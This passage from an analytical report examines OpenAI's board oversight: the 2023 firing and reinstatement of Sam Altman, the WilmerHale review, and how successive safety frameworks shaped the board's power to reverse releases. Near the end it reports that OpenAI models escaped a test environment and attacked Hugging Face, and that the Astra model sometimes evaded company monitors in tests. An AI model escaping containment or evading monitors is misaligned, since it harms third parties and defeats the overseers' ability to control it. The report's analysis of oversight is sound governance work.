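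Miscommunication could explain some of this. Altman might have taken an offhand remark by Kwon as a legal conclusion, or turned a tentative view into a firm one. Murati herself used the mild word "misalignment" for the gap between the two men's accounts. But a general denial does little to answer her specific testimony that Altman's statement was untrue and that he had a wider habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

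Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She had a very hard job and wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She was not accusing him of hiding a dangerous model. She wanted him to remain chief executive and criticized the board for dismissing him by a process that nobody could trust. She has since founded a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to damage OpenAI, but her support for his return suggests she was not simply trying to bring him down.

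In a December 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023), Toner also said the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety. An outside law firm later found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Both statements are compatible with the directors' complaint that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. Nobody has shown that he misled them into accepting a catastrophic risk. McCauley testified that the board's mandate was to oversee the for-profit company and that its main way of doing so was "being called into question". She said the directors had little confidence that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions.

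McCauley and Toner have their own reasons to stress this. They voted to remove Altman, failed, and lost their seats, so a record of repeated deception makes their decision look better. Musk's lawyers also had an interest in showing the jury the most damaging parts of McCauley's and Toner's video depositions. Sutskever was deposed nearly two years after the events and could not recall exactly what D'Angelo had said when asking for the screenshots, or when he had asked. The screenshots should be more reliable than anyone's recollection, but they mostly record what Murati saw and chose to pass on.

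### What the directors could have checked

The directors could have checked several of Altman's statements without technical knowledge. They could have asked to see the DSB's decisions to find out whether it had approved each of three features. Murati asked Kwon whether the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, and the directors had the authority to do the same. The fund's legal papers would have shown who owned it.

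Toner and McCauley had few regular contacts inside the company. Sutskever testified that he did not interact with them often in 2023. He saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings, and thought Toner did not attend every meeting in person. He blamed the rushed dismissal of Altman on the board's inexperience "in board matters".

Staff who wanted to speak to directors also faced pressure. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, after Murati complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. If this is accurate, the directors nearly lost the person who later gave them much of their information. It would also help explain why they collected evidence in secret, although secrecy made it harder to check that evidence with people such as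 Kwon and Lightcap.

The directors had no comparable way to check for things that Altman left out, which is why the board missed the launch of ChatGPT and the test in India. Better questions would not have solved this, so the board needed a standing rule that staff tell it directly about every planned major release and every DSB decision. Even a part-time board could have imposed that rule and read the resulting list.

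With a complete set of DSB papers, the directors could have confirmed that a review had taken place and perhaps noticed obvious gaps, but judging the review's quality would have been much harder. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. To find out whether the testers had missed a dangerous capability, the directors would have needed technical experts who reported to the board instead of to Altman.

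## Why could the board not make the firing of Sam Altman hold?

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back four days later. The directors gave way because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which already had the computers and a license to the technology. No court had overturned the decision, and nobody outside the board could vote the directors out. The episode is the best evidence that the board's legal powers could be hard to use, though it is weaker evidence about whether the board could take milder measures, such as delaying a model's release.

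### Five days in November

Sutskever had long wanted to replace Altman, but he testified that it was not feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). On November 16, he, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document, which came out at the Musk trial. The vote was 4–0, and the only other directors were Altman and Brockman.

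The board announced the dismissal the next day. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. He quit within hours. Three more senior people then left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Altman testified in 2026 that he had told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they had answered that it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

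Over the weekend the directors negotiated with OpenAI's executives, who warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Employees later quoted the remark against the board. It was a defensible statement of her duty, because the charity existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. A board that could never accept the loss of the company would have to give in to anyone who could threaten to destroy it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he did not think these qualified.

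The directors also briefly considered merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. By then the board badly needed a management team willing to work with it, and a merger would have provided one. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

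On Sunday, November 19, the directors refused to reinstate Altman. They also replaced Murati, who had moved to rehire him, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft committed the same day to hiring Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to join them. On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to accept that offer unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces these demands. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times (2023).

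Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter. Sutskever also signed, after apologizing for his part in the dismissal. His change of mind had no immediate legal effect, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four seats and could have kept Altman out. They were reportedly willing to test whether employees would quit.

They settled late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman would return as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened, as Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. The outgoing directors avoided a complete defeat. Employees had demanded that every director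 resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately got theirs back.

### Reasons the staff never heard

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman without explaining why. But they needed employees to keep working for his successor, and employees had little reason to do so if they thought the board had acted on a whim. The signers of the letter complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations, PYMNTS reported. Murati testified that she also pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company was "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times.

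The board couldn't convince even Shear, whom it had chosen to replace Murati. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he could not get clear answers from board members either. He called OpenAI's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

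On Sunday the board published a second statement, saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This was closer to the directors' real complaint but still did not mention any incident. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors were hearing at the time that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, employees were getting a simple story from the two men and almost nothing from the board.

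The directors may have had good reasons to withhold details about why they fired Altman. Giving details would probably have exposed Murati and Sutskever as their sources. Much of the evidence was also secondhand, and Sutskever knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing the other people named in his memo, so the directors might have published accusations they could not prove. Secrecy before the vote had stopped Altman from organizing against it, but it also meant the directors had not tested their evidence or prepared anyone to defend the decision.

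Toner put much of the blame on Murati. She testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, but that Murati then seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's text messages partly support Toner's account. On the Sunday night, she told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" for their decision, so she knew much more than the staff did when she signed the letter. But by Toner's own account, Murati had told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal. They knew that her support was conditional, and they had no other ally in management.

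### A share sale worth up to $1 billion

Many employees also stood to lose money. OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023), citing The Information, reported that the sale might close as early as the following month. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected a sale, or expected a lower price.

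The sale was back on track as soon as Altman returned. Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Split equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, though the real average was presumably lower because former employees and other investors could sell too. The independent directors held no equity, so they were free to put the mission first, but they were asking employees to accept a financial loss that the directors would not share.

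OpenAI had warned employees since 2019 that its mission came before the value of their shares. That warning protected the board from claims that it owed employees a profit, but it did not stop them from quitting. Moving to Microsoft would not have preserved the value of their OpenAI shares. Employees with shares to sell therefore had more to gain if their threat to leave brought Altman back than if they actually left.

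It is not clear how many signed for this reason. Their letter was about the directors' competence and care for the mission, but people worried about their money may well prefer to talk about something else. Sutskever held equity and testified that he was not concerned about losing it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a trial report reposted by SarkariForms. Her testimony is a good reason not to treat all 747 signatures as votes of confidence in Altman. Once most colleagues seemed ready to leave, even an employee who sympathized with the board could reasonably conclude that only Altman's return would keep OpenAI together.

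### Microsoft's offer

Staff could make this threat because Microsoft had assured them, according to their letter, that there were jobs for everyone. The American Bazaar reported Nadella's testimony that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and potentially much of OpenAI's staff.

Microsoft could also have given them the means to continue. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, built supercomputers for it and obtained a license to develop products from its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's report of Nadella's testimony. During the crisis, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Asked about this at the trial, he said he had been referring to the technology and trying to reassure people that it would not disappear if OpenAI collapsed.

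If the staff had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI's name, contracts and models, but they would have had hardly anyone to run or improve the models. The same researchers would have been working under Altman at a company with no duty to put humanity ahead of its shareholders. The board had dismissed Altman to keep proper oversight of AI development, and it would have lost oversight of most of the people doing that work. This was a much stronger reason to give in than the financial losses of investors, whom the directors had no duty to protect. Some investors were exploring legal action, but the board settled before any case reached court.

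Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing the letter was easier than changing jobs, and Microsoft might have struggled to absorb hundreds of people at once without disrupting their work. Some would probably have joined other companies. Murati asked Nadella for public support because she feared losing researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk). Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining or starting a competitor. Even far fewer departures could have crippled OpenAI if they had included the leading researchers.

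Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy the company, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. Failing to foresee a revolt was perhaps the directors' worst miscalculation, as they might otherwise have planned the announcement very differently. McCauley testified that she had believed OpenAI's nonprofit structure could "resist pressure from investors". The structure gave investors no vote, but it offered no comparable protection against a walkout that the largest investor was willing to fund.

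Microsoft's influence continued while OpenAI was choosing new directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. By his account, Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and the board could have ignored it. One successful suggestion does not show that Microsoft controlled the appointments, but it is troubling that a commercial partner was commenting on candidates for a charity's board, and objecting to them because of competition and not the mission. Campbell had a different concern, that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

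### The WilmerHale review

The new board assigned Taylor and Summers to oversee the promised review, and on December 8, 2023, they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the previous board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The findings are compatible, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without being obliged to.

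WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. But WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of November 17 had accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman. That finding counts modestly in the directors' favor, but leaves open whether they were right about him.

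The finding about product safety rules out the theory that the directors fired Altman because they had learned of a dangerous new model. But their distrust included what he told them about safety reviews, and a director who objected to no existing product could still doubt that the board could oversee a more dangerous one.

OpenAI never published a full report, and its summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust. Outsiders cannot tell which accusations the lawyers investigated, or whether they believed Murati's account of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. The lawyers may never have written a report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said they had submitted one, but Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's 2026 investigation said they never produced a written one. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings and findings, which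 is consistent with either account.

Taylor and Summers were also in an awkward position when overseeing the investigation. They had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to go would have forced them to reopen the crisis. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The summary is useful evidence of how the old board acted, since some of its findings help the former directors. It is much weaker evidence that Altman had been honest with them, because readers cannot check the facts behind it.

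Based on the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. It also elected Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, as directors along with Desmond-Hellmann. The board adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy.

### Would a decision to delay a model have failed too?

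A board that could not dismiss its chief executive might still be able to stop him from releasing a model, because a delay would threaten employees much less. Altman would still be in charge, so staff would have no ousted leader to follow and Microsoft would have no obvious reason to set up a rival laboratory. A delay of a few weeks might annoy investors but would be unlikely to wreck a share sale. The board would not need to find a new chief executive over a weekend, and it could allow the release once the company had fixed the problem.

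The directors would also find it easier to explain delaying a model than firing Altman. In November 2023 they had to use private conversations and screenshots to persuade people that a popular leader was untrustworthy. To justify a delay, they could point to test results or missing safeguards, and at least some of the company's safety researchers would probably agree with them. Campbell, who signed the letter to keep OpenAI together, would have had no such reason to oppose a short delay for safety testing.

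These advantages shrink as the commercial stakes grow. If the directors held back OpenAI's most important model for six months while competitors released theirs, employees could again fear for their shares, and researchers might leave for a lab that would let them release their work. Microsoft might also press for the release, or use its license to launch a product itself. The board would have to defend its decision for months, and in November 2023 it could not defend the firing for a week.

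A delay also depends on the chief executive's cooperation. The directors cannot disable a model themselves, so they rely on Altman to pass on their order and on his staff to tell them whether the company has obeyed it. If he refused, or only appeared to comply, their strongest response would be to dismiss him. Altman and the directors both know that his 2023 dismissal was reversed, which makes the threat less convincing. To make it credible again, the board would need a successor prepared to defend the dismissal to the staff, and evidence it could publish the same day.

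## What did the December 2023 framework let the board reverse?

Under the Preparedness Framework, the board could reverse any decision OpenAI's executives made about a model's catastrophic risks, including a decision to release it. OpenAI published the framework on December 18, 2023, four weeks after the directors agreed to take Altman back. The reversal right probably added little to the board's legal power, because the nonprofit already had full control of the business. OpenAI's promise to send the directors regular reports on dangerous capabilities was more useful, because they had received no such reports before they dismissed Altman. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it kept the reversal right but dropped most of the reporting promises.

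### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tracked four sources of these risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. Staff rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without the model's safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards, and develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

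Under the framework (OpenAI, 2023), the Preparedness team ran the tests and kept the scores. Every month, it had to send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), Leadership and the board a report on current and expected risks. The SAG assessed each case the team or others submitted. Its chair then forwarded the case to Leadership, with a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them, and shared it with the board. Leadership, which meant Altman or his delegate, made the decision and oversaw any safeguards it required. Leadership could also decide without the SAG, which had no power to "filibuster".

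The board was the last step in the decision process. OpenAI wrote that the board could review decisions, demand reports and, where necessary, "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The power to mandate a revised course let the directors change a decision as well as reverse it, for example by telling Leadership to release a model to fewer customers or to run more tests first.

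Leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board, which could object to a candidate but had no veto. Altman therefore chose the people who advised him and the person who summarized their advice for the board. Members served for a year, and Leadership could reappoint them. The chair made any final decisions for the group, so a member who disagreed had no stated way to take a dissent to the directors. The SAG had to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety" and treat a pause as a last resort.

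The Preparedness team's monthly report was a better source for the directors because it came directly from the people who ran the tests. But OpenAI allowed "the SAG Chair, OpenAI Leadership, and/or BoD" to change how often the team wrote it. Read literally, this let Leadership alone make the report annual.

The framework also had a fast track for emergencies. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG for an urgent review, and the SAG chair would coordinate an immediate response with Leadership. The directors would presumably still have received the SAG's case, but OpenAI did not say that anyone had to alert them. It makes sense not to wait for a board meeting in an emergency, but OpenAI could have required a phone call to the board's chair without slowing the response.

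OpenAI also promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results, on a schedule set by the SAG or when Leadership or the board requested it. These audits were the closest the directors came to having their own technical experts. An auditor could repeat the tests or examine the methods, so the board did not have to rely entirely on the company's staff. The SAG also had to call for safety drills, preferably at least once a year, in which staff would practice responding to an emergency and see how well their response held up under "the pressures of our business or our culture".

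### A model that scores "high"

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that gives anyone with an introductory biology course real help in making a known biological weapon. Under the 2023 framework, that risk is "high". It would be "medium" if the model helped only experts. Staff train the model to refuse dangerous requests and repeat the tests, but determined users can still get the help, so the score stays "high". A competitor is about to release a similar model, and Altman wants to release OpenAI's first.

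The framework does not allow the release. The Preparedness team sends its results to the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair recommends holding the model back until the safeguards improve. Altman and the directors receive the case, and Altman has to decide.

Altman could accept the delay, or he could limit the release to trusted customers, which OpenAI said might be an effective safeguard, and ask for a new score. He could also dispute the score, because Leadership had the final say on changes to the scorecard. If he concluded that the model's help was not "meaningfully improved" compared with what a student could already find, he could approve a rating of medium and release the model without breaking any rule. He could also change the rule. Any team could propose an amendment to the framework, with the evidence for and against it, and the proposal went through the SAG to Leadership like any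 other case.

The directors could reverse Altman in all of these situations, but some would be much easier to notice. If he released a model with a score of high, he would be breaking a published limit, which a director could see without technical knowledge. A change of score from high to medium would look like a routine technical correction, especially if the SAG chair supported it. The board would have to realize that the new score had effectively decided the release, and then judge whether the score was right.

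If the directors objected, they could restore the old score, forbid the release or demand better safeguards. Altman would then be responsible for carrying out an order he had opposed.

### Gaps in the reversal right

OpenAI did not promise to tell the board about a decision before acting on it. It said the directors would "receive appropriate documentation (i.e., without needing to proactively ask)", but it set no deadline and no waiting period between a decision and a release. It also said the board "may review certain decisions taken", which suggests a review after the fact and does not specify which decisions. In most cases, the SAG's recommendation would have given the directors some warning. If Leadership decided without the SAG, there might have been no recommendation to share, and the directors could have learned of the decision and the release on the same day.

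A late reversal would still be useful for a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers, because the company can switch it off. It wouldn't help if OpenAI had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A reversal also can't undo harm users have already caused.

It is also unclear how much the directors would see. OpenAI said its reports and decisions would be visible to the board and within the company, "with redactions as needed given internal compartmentalization of research work". OpenAI may have meant the redactions only for employees, but the wording could also cover directors. The board would need the most sensitive results to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

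OpenAI did not say what majority the board needed, so the ordinary rules for board votes presumably applied. In December 2023, when there were three voting directors, two could have reversed a decision. From March 2024, a reversal would have needed four of seven votes, and Altman held one of the seven. The framework did not prevent him from voting on whether to reverse his own decision, although the stronger conflict-of-interest policy the board adopted that month may have dealt with this.

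The only standard for a reversal was "where necessary". This could mean that the board should step in only if Leadership had broken the framework, or whenever a majority disagreed with Leadership's judgment. The broader reading is more convincing, because OpenAI called the board its "ultimate governing body", and a policy about AI risks could hardly take away the directors' legal authority over the company. But executives could still use the vague wording to argue against a reversal. OpenAI admitted that its estimates of where the risk levels begin were "speculative", so executives could nearly always say that the evidence was too uncertain to make a reversal necessary.

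The right applied to "a decision", not only to an approval, so the directors could presumably overturn a refusal and order Leadership to release a model it wanted to hold back. The limit on models that scored high would still apply unless the board also changed the framework. This power follows from the board's position at the top of the organization, though it sounds odd in a safety rule. How much the right protected against unsafe releases therefore depended on the directors, and a company with a cautious chief executive and a commercially minded board would have been safer without it.

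The board might also have had no decision to reverse, because directors can't overrule a decision to skip a review if they never hear about it. The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the model needed a review at all. The framework helped by requiring tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts gains in efficiency) more than doubled. But OpenAI did not say who would settle a disagreement about whether a particular model needed testing.

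Finally, little bound OpenAI to the framework, which the company called a "living document" and a beta version. It was a policy, not a contract, and there was no penalty for ignoring it. Leadership could amend it unless the board objected. OpenAI named no outside enforcer, so only the directors could have enforced it if Altman had disregarded it. The framework did make a violation more embarrassing and gave employees a published text to quote when they thought the company was cutting corners.

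### The wording of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of the framework on April 15, 2025, seven months after it had turned the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) into an oversight committee. The introduction to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that Leadership "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and that the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions". Read alone, the introduction could suggest that the board had lost its power to reverse Leadership's decisions.

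Appendix B of the 2025 framework, on decision-making, keeps the 2023 sentence on reversing decisions and changes only the abbreviation for the board. The sentence before it now assigns review to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In 2023 the board could both review and reverse decisions, whereas in 2025 the SSC reviews them and "the Board" may reverse them. Read strictly, a committee without executives would have to persuade a full board that included Altman to reverse a decision. The directors could have given the committee the power to act alone in the unpublished September 2024 document that apparently defines its role, but nobody could tell from the framework whether they did.

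The larger changes concern what the directors receive.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | The Preparedness team reports monthly to the SAG, Leadership and the board | OpenAI promises the board no regular report |
| Recommendations | The SAG chair sends each case to Leadership and shares it with the board | The SAG sends its recommendations to Leadership |
| SAG members | Leadership appoints them in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints them |
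| Outside checks | The board can request an audit of the test results | OpenAI works with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
| Documents | The board receives them without having to ask | The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Reversal | The board may reverse a decision or order a different one | The same |

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it would "evaluate, govern, and disclose". Its list of 12 key changes includes making safety drills a lower priority but omits the end of the monthly report to the board.

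Once OpenAI had a safety committee (the SSC), it may have simply moved the reports into the committee's procedures, which are not public. The SSC may well have received more information in 2025 than the full board did in 2023. But the published version replaced the right to receive information with a right to ask for it. The directors who missed the launch of ChatGPT also had the authority to ask questions, and it had not helped them.

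OpenAI also removed the clear limit that would have stopped the model in the biology example. The new version has no score for a model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI can release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The SAG assesses whether they do, and Leadership makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI had a good reason for the change. It had come to see repeating the capability tests on a model with safeguards as a "flawed approach", and it wanted to examine each safeguard more thoroughly. This is probably better science, but it makes the board's job harder. Directors who want to reverse a release can no longer point to a score above the limit, so they have to disagree with the company's experts about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

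AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, was also mixed. It called the new version "clearly better" than the old one but "underspecified", and criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked. The lack of a defined standard also makes it hard for the directors to hold executives accountable.

The framework now also covered fewer decisions. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with a model's ability to act or copy itself without human direction, into a category for further research. The board could still intervene in these areas under its general authority, but it could expect fewer reports about them. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to acknowledge the change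 publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and conclude that it was not meaningfully increasing the overall risk. It would not have to ask the board first, even though directors should want to see any decision to lower safeguards because of a competitor.

In one improvement relevant to the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, the new version has the SAG decide whether the framework covers a model when staff disagree. The framework also explicitly covers some systems that OpenAI uses only internally.

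### The Frontier Governance Framework and California law

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with new laws on advanced AI. Its purpose is narrower than that of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document is the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires OpenAI to publish, and it summarizes the company's safety rules for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. CIO Dive, a trade publication, described the California law as requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk.

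The board has little part in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company promises to present material updates to the document to the SSC "for oversight", and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for the purposes of EU law. OpenAI doesn't mention any right of the nonprofit's directors to approve or reverse a release. It doesn't say who approves one, and refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

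The new document has legal force that the Preparedness Framework lacked when OpenAI first wrote it. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that a developer can face penalties under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework. As enacted in 2025, the California law set penalties of up to $1 million per violation and let only the state's attorney general sue for them. That is very little money for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI would probably worry more about a public lawsuit by the attorney general, who also negotiated the 2025 restructuring agreement.

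The penalty does little to protect the board's right to reverse decisions. If OpenAI made a major change to the Frontier Governance Framework without presenting it to the SSC, it would be breaking its own rules, and California could take it to court. If Altman ignored a board order to hold back a model, he would be violating the Preparedness Framework, but he might not be violating the document that SB 53 enforces. The state could argue that OpenAI had made Appendix B part of that document by referring to it, but this argument seems weak because OpenAI offered the appendix only as "additional detail".

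Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down" version of the old one. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards, and will work with outside testers when a release calls for it. In the new document, OpenAI doesn't promise to stop, and says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. The new rules also apply mainly to models OpenAI has released, and less to those it uses internally.

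The criticism is largely fair, but it omits one way in which the new document is stricter. The new document covers single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the 2025 Preparedness Framework addresses death or grave injury to thousands of people, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The new document also restores harmful manipulation, which resembles the persuasion risk that OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025.

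OpenAI says it has two documents because one meets legal requirements and the other describes practices that go further. This is plausible, and any company would be careful about what it promises in a document that a state can enforce. But the arrangement still leaves the board's power to reverse decisions as a promise that OpenAI can break without a clear risk of a penalty.

### Astra and the overdue revision

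OpenAI said in the April 2025 framework that none of its models had reached the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework before any did. It had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company was still dealing with an incident disclosed in July, in which other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also said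 it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite had already begun.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 without waiting for the new text. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on September 3. That month, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and argued that the company was improvising safeguards it should have written down in advance.

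OpenAI can reply that it did specify its safeguards, but in blog posts rather than in the framework. The safeguards included stricter isolation of test environments, monitoring that could stop unauthorized actions, and limits on who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development while it worked on these safeguards. The delay partly meets the promise to halt, although smaller-scale training continued. Neither the delay nor the blog posts meet the expectation that OpenAI would update the framework first.

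The order matters because directors can compare a decision with safeguards the company wrote down beforehand. With Astra, the executives designed the safeguards and declared them sufficient within a few weeks. To challenge that conclusion, a director would have had to weigh mixed evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security limits, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Under Appendix B, Leadership decided whether to accept that risk, and the board could have reversed its decision.

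OpenAI does not mention the board or the SSC in any of these three publications. The directors may still have been involved, since the company has no obligation to publish their reviews. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether anyone on the board agreed to release a Critical model before OpenAI had revised its rules.

The first step of the decision process may also have changed that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and commented that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin added the denial the next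 day and admitted that she should have asked for comment first. Both sides seem to agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but to disagree about whether those people still form a team. In 2023 OpenAI had made the Preparedness team responsible for covering all the risks in one monthly report to the board. If nobody does that now, the directors will have to combine the information themselves.

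OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document the safety of every major training run before continuing it, and says the company is preparing a framework for this. These documents could be very useful to directors if OpenAI sends them to the board. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

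The April 2025 version therefore still seems to be in force. It refers to a single board of directors, but since October 2025 the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation have each had their own. OpenAI has not specified in the framework which board may now reverse a decision. The nonprofit's board is more likely, because the SSC belongs to it, but the corporation's board manages the business.

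## How did the 2024 safety committee begin, and what did independence change?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory group in which OpenAI employees, including Altman, outnumbered outside directors. In September 2024 the employees left, and OpenAI announced that the committee had authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release. Four outside directors now had the specific job of overseeing releases, an improvement on leaving the work to a part-time board that included Altman. But they still got their information from executives, and OpenAI did not make clear whether they could stop a release without the other directors' agreement.

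### The departures of May 2024

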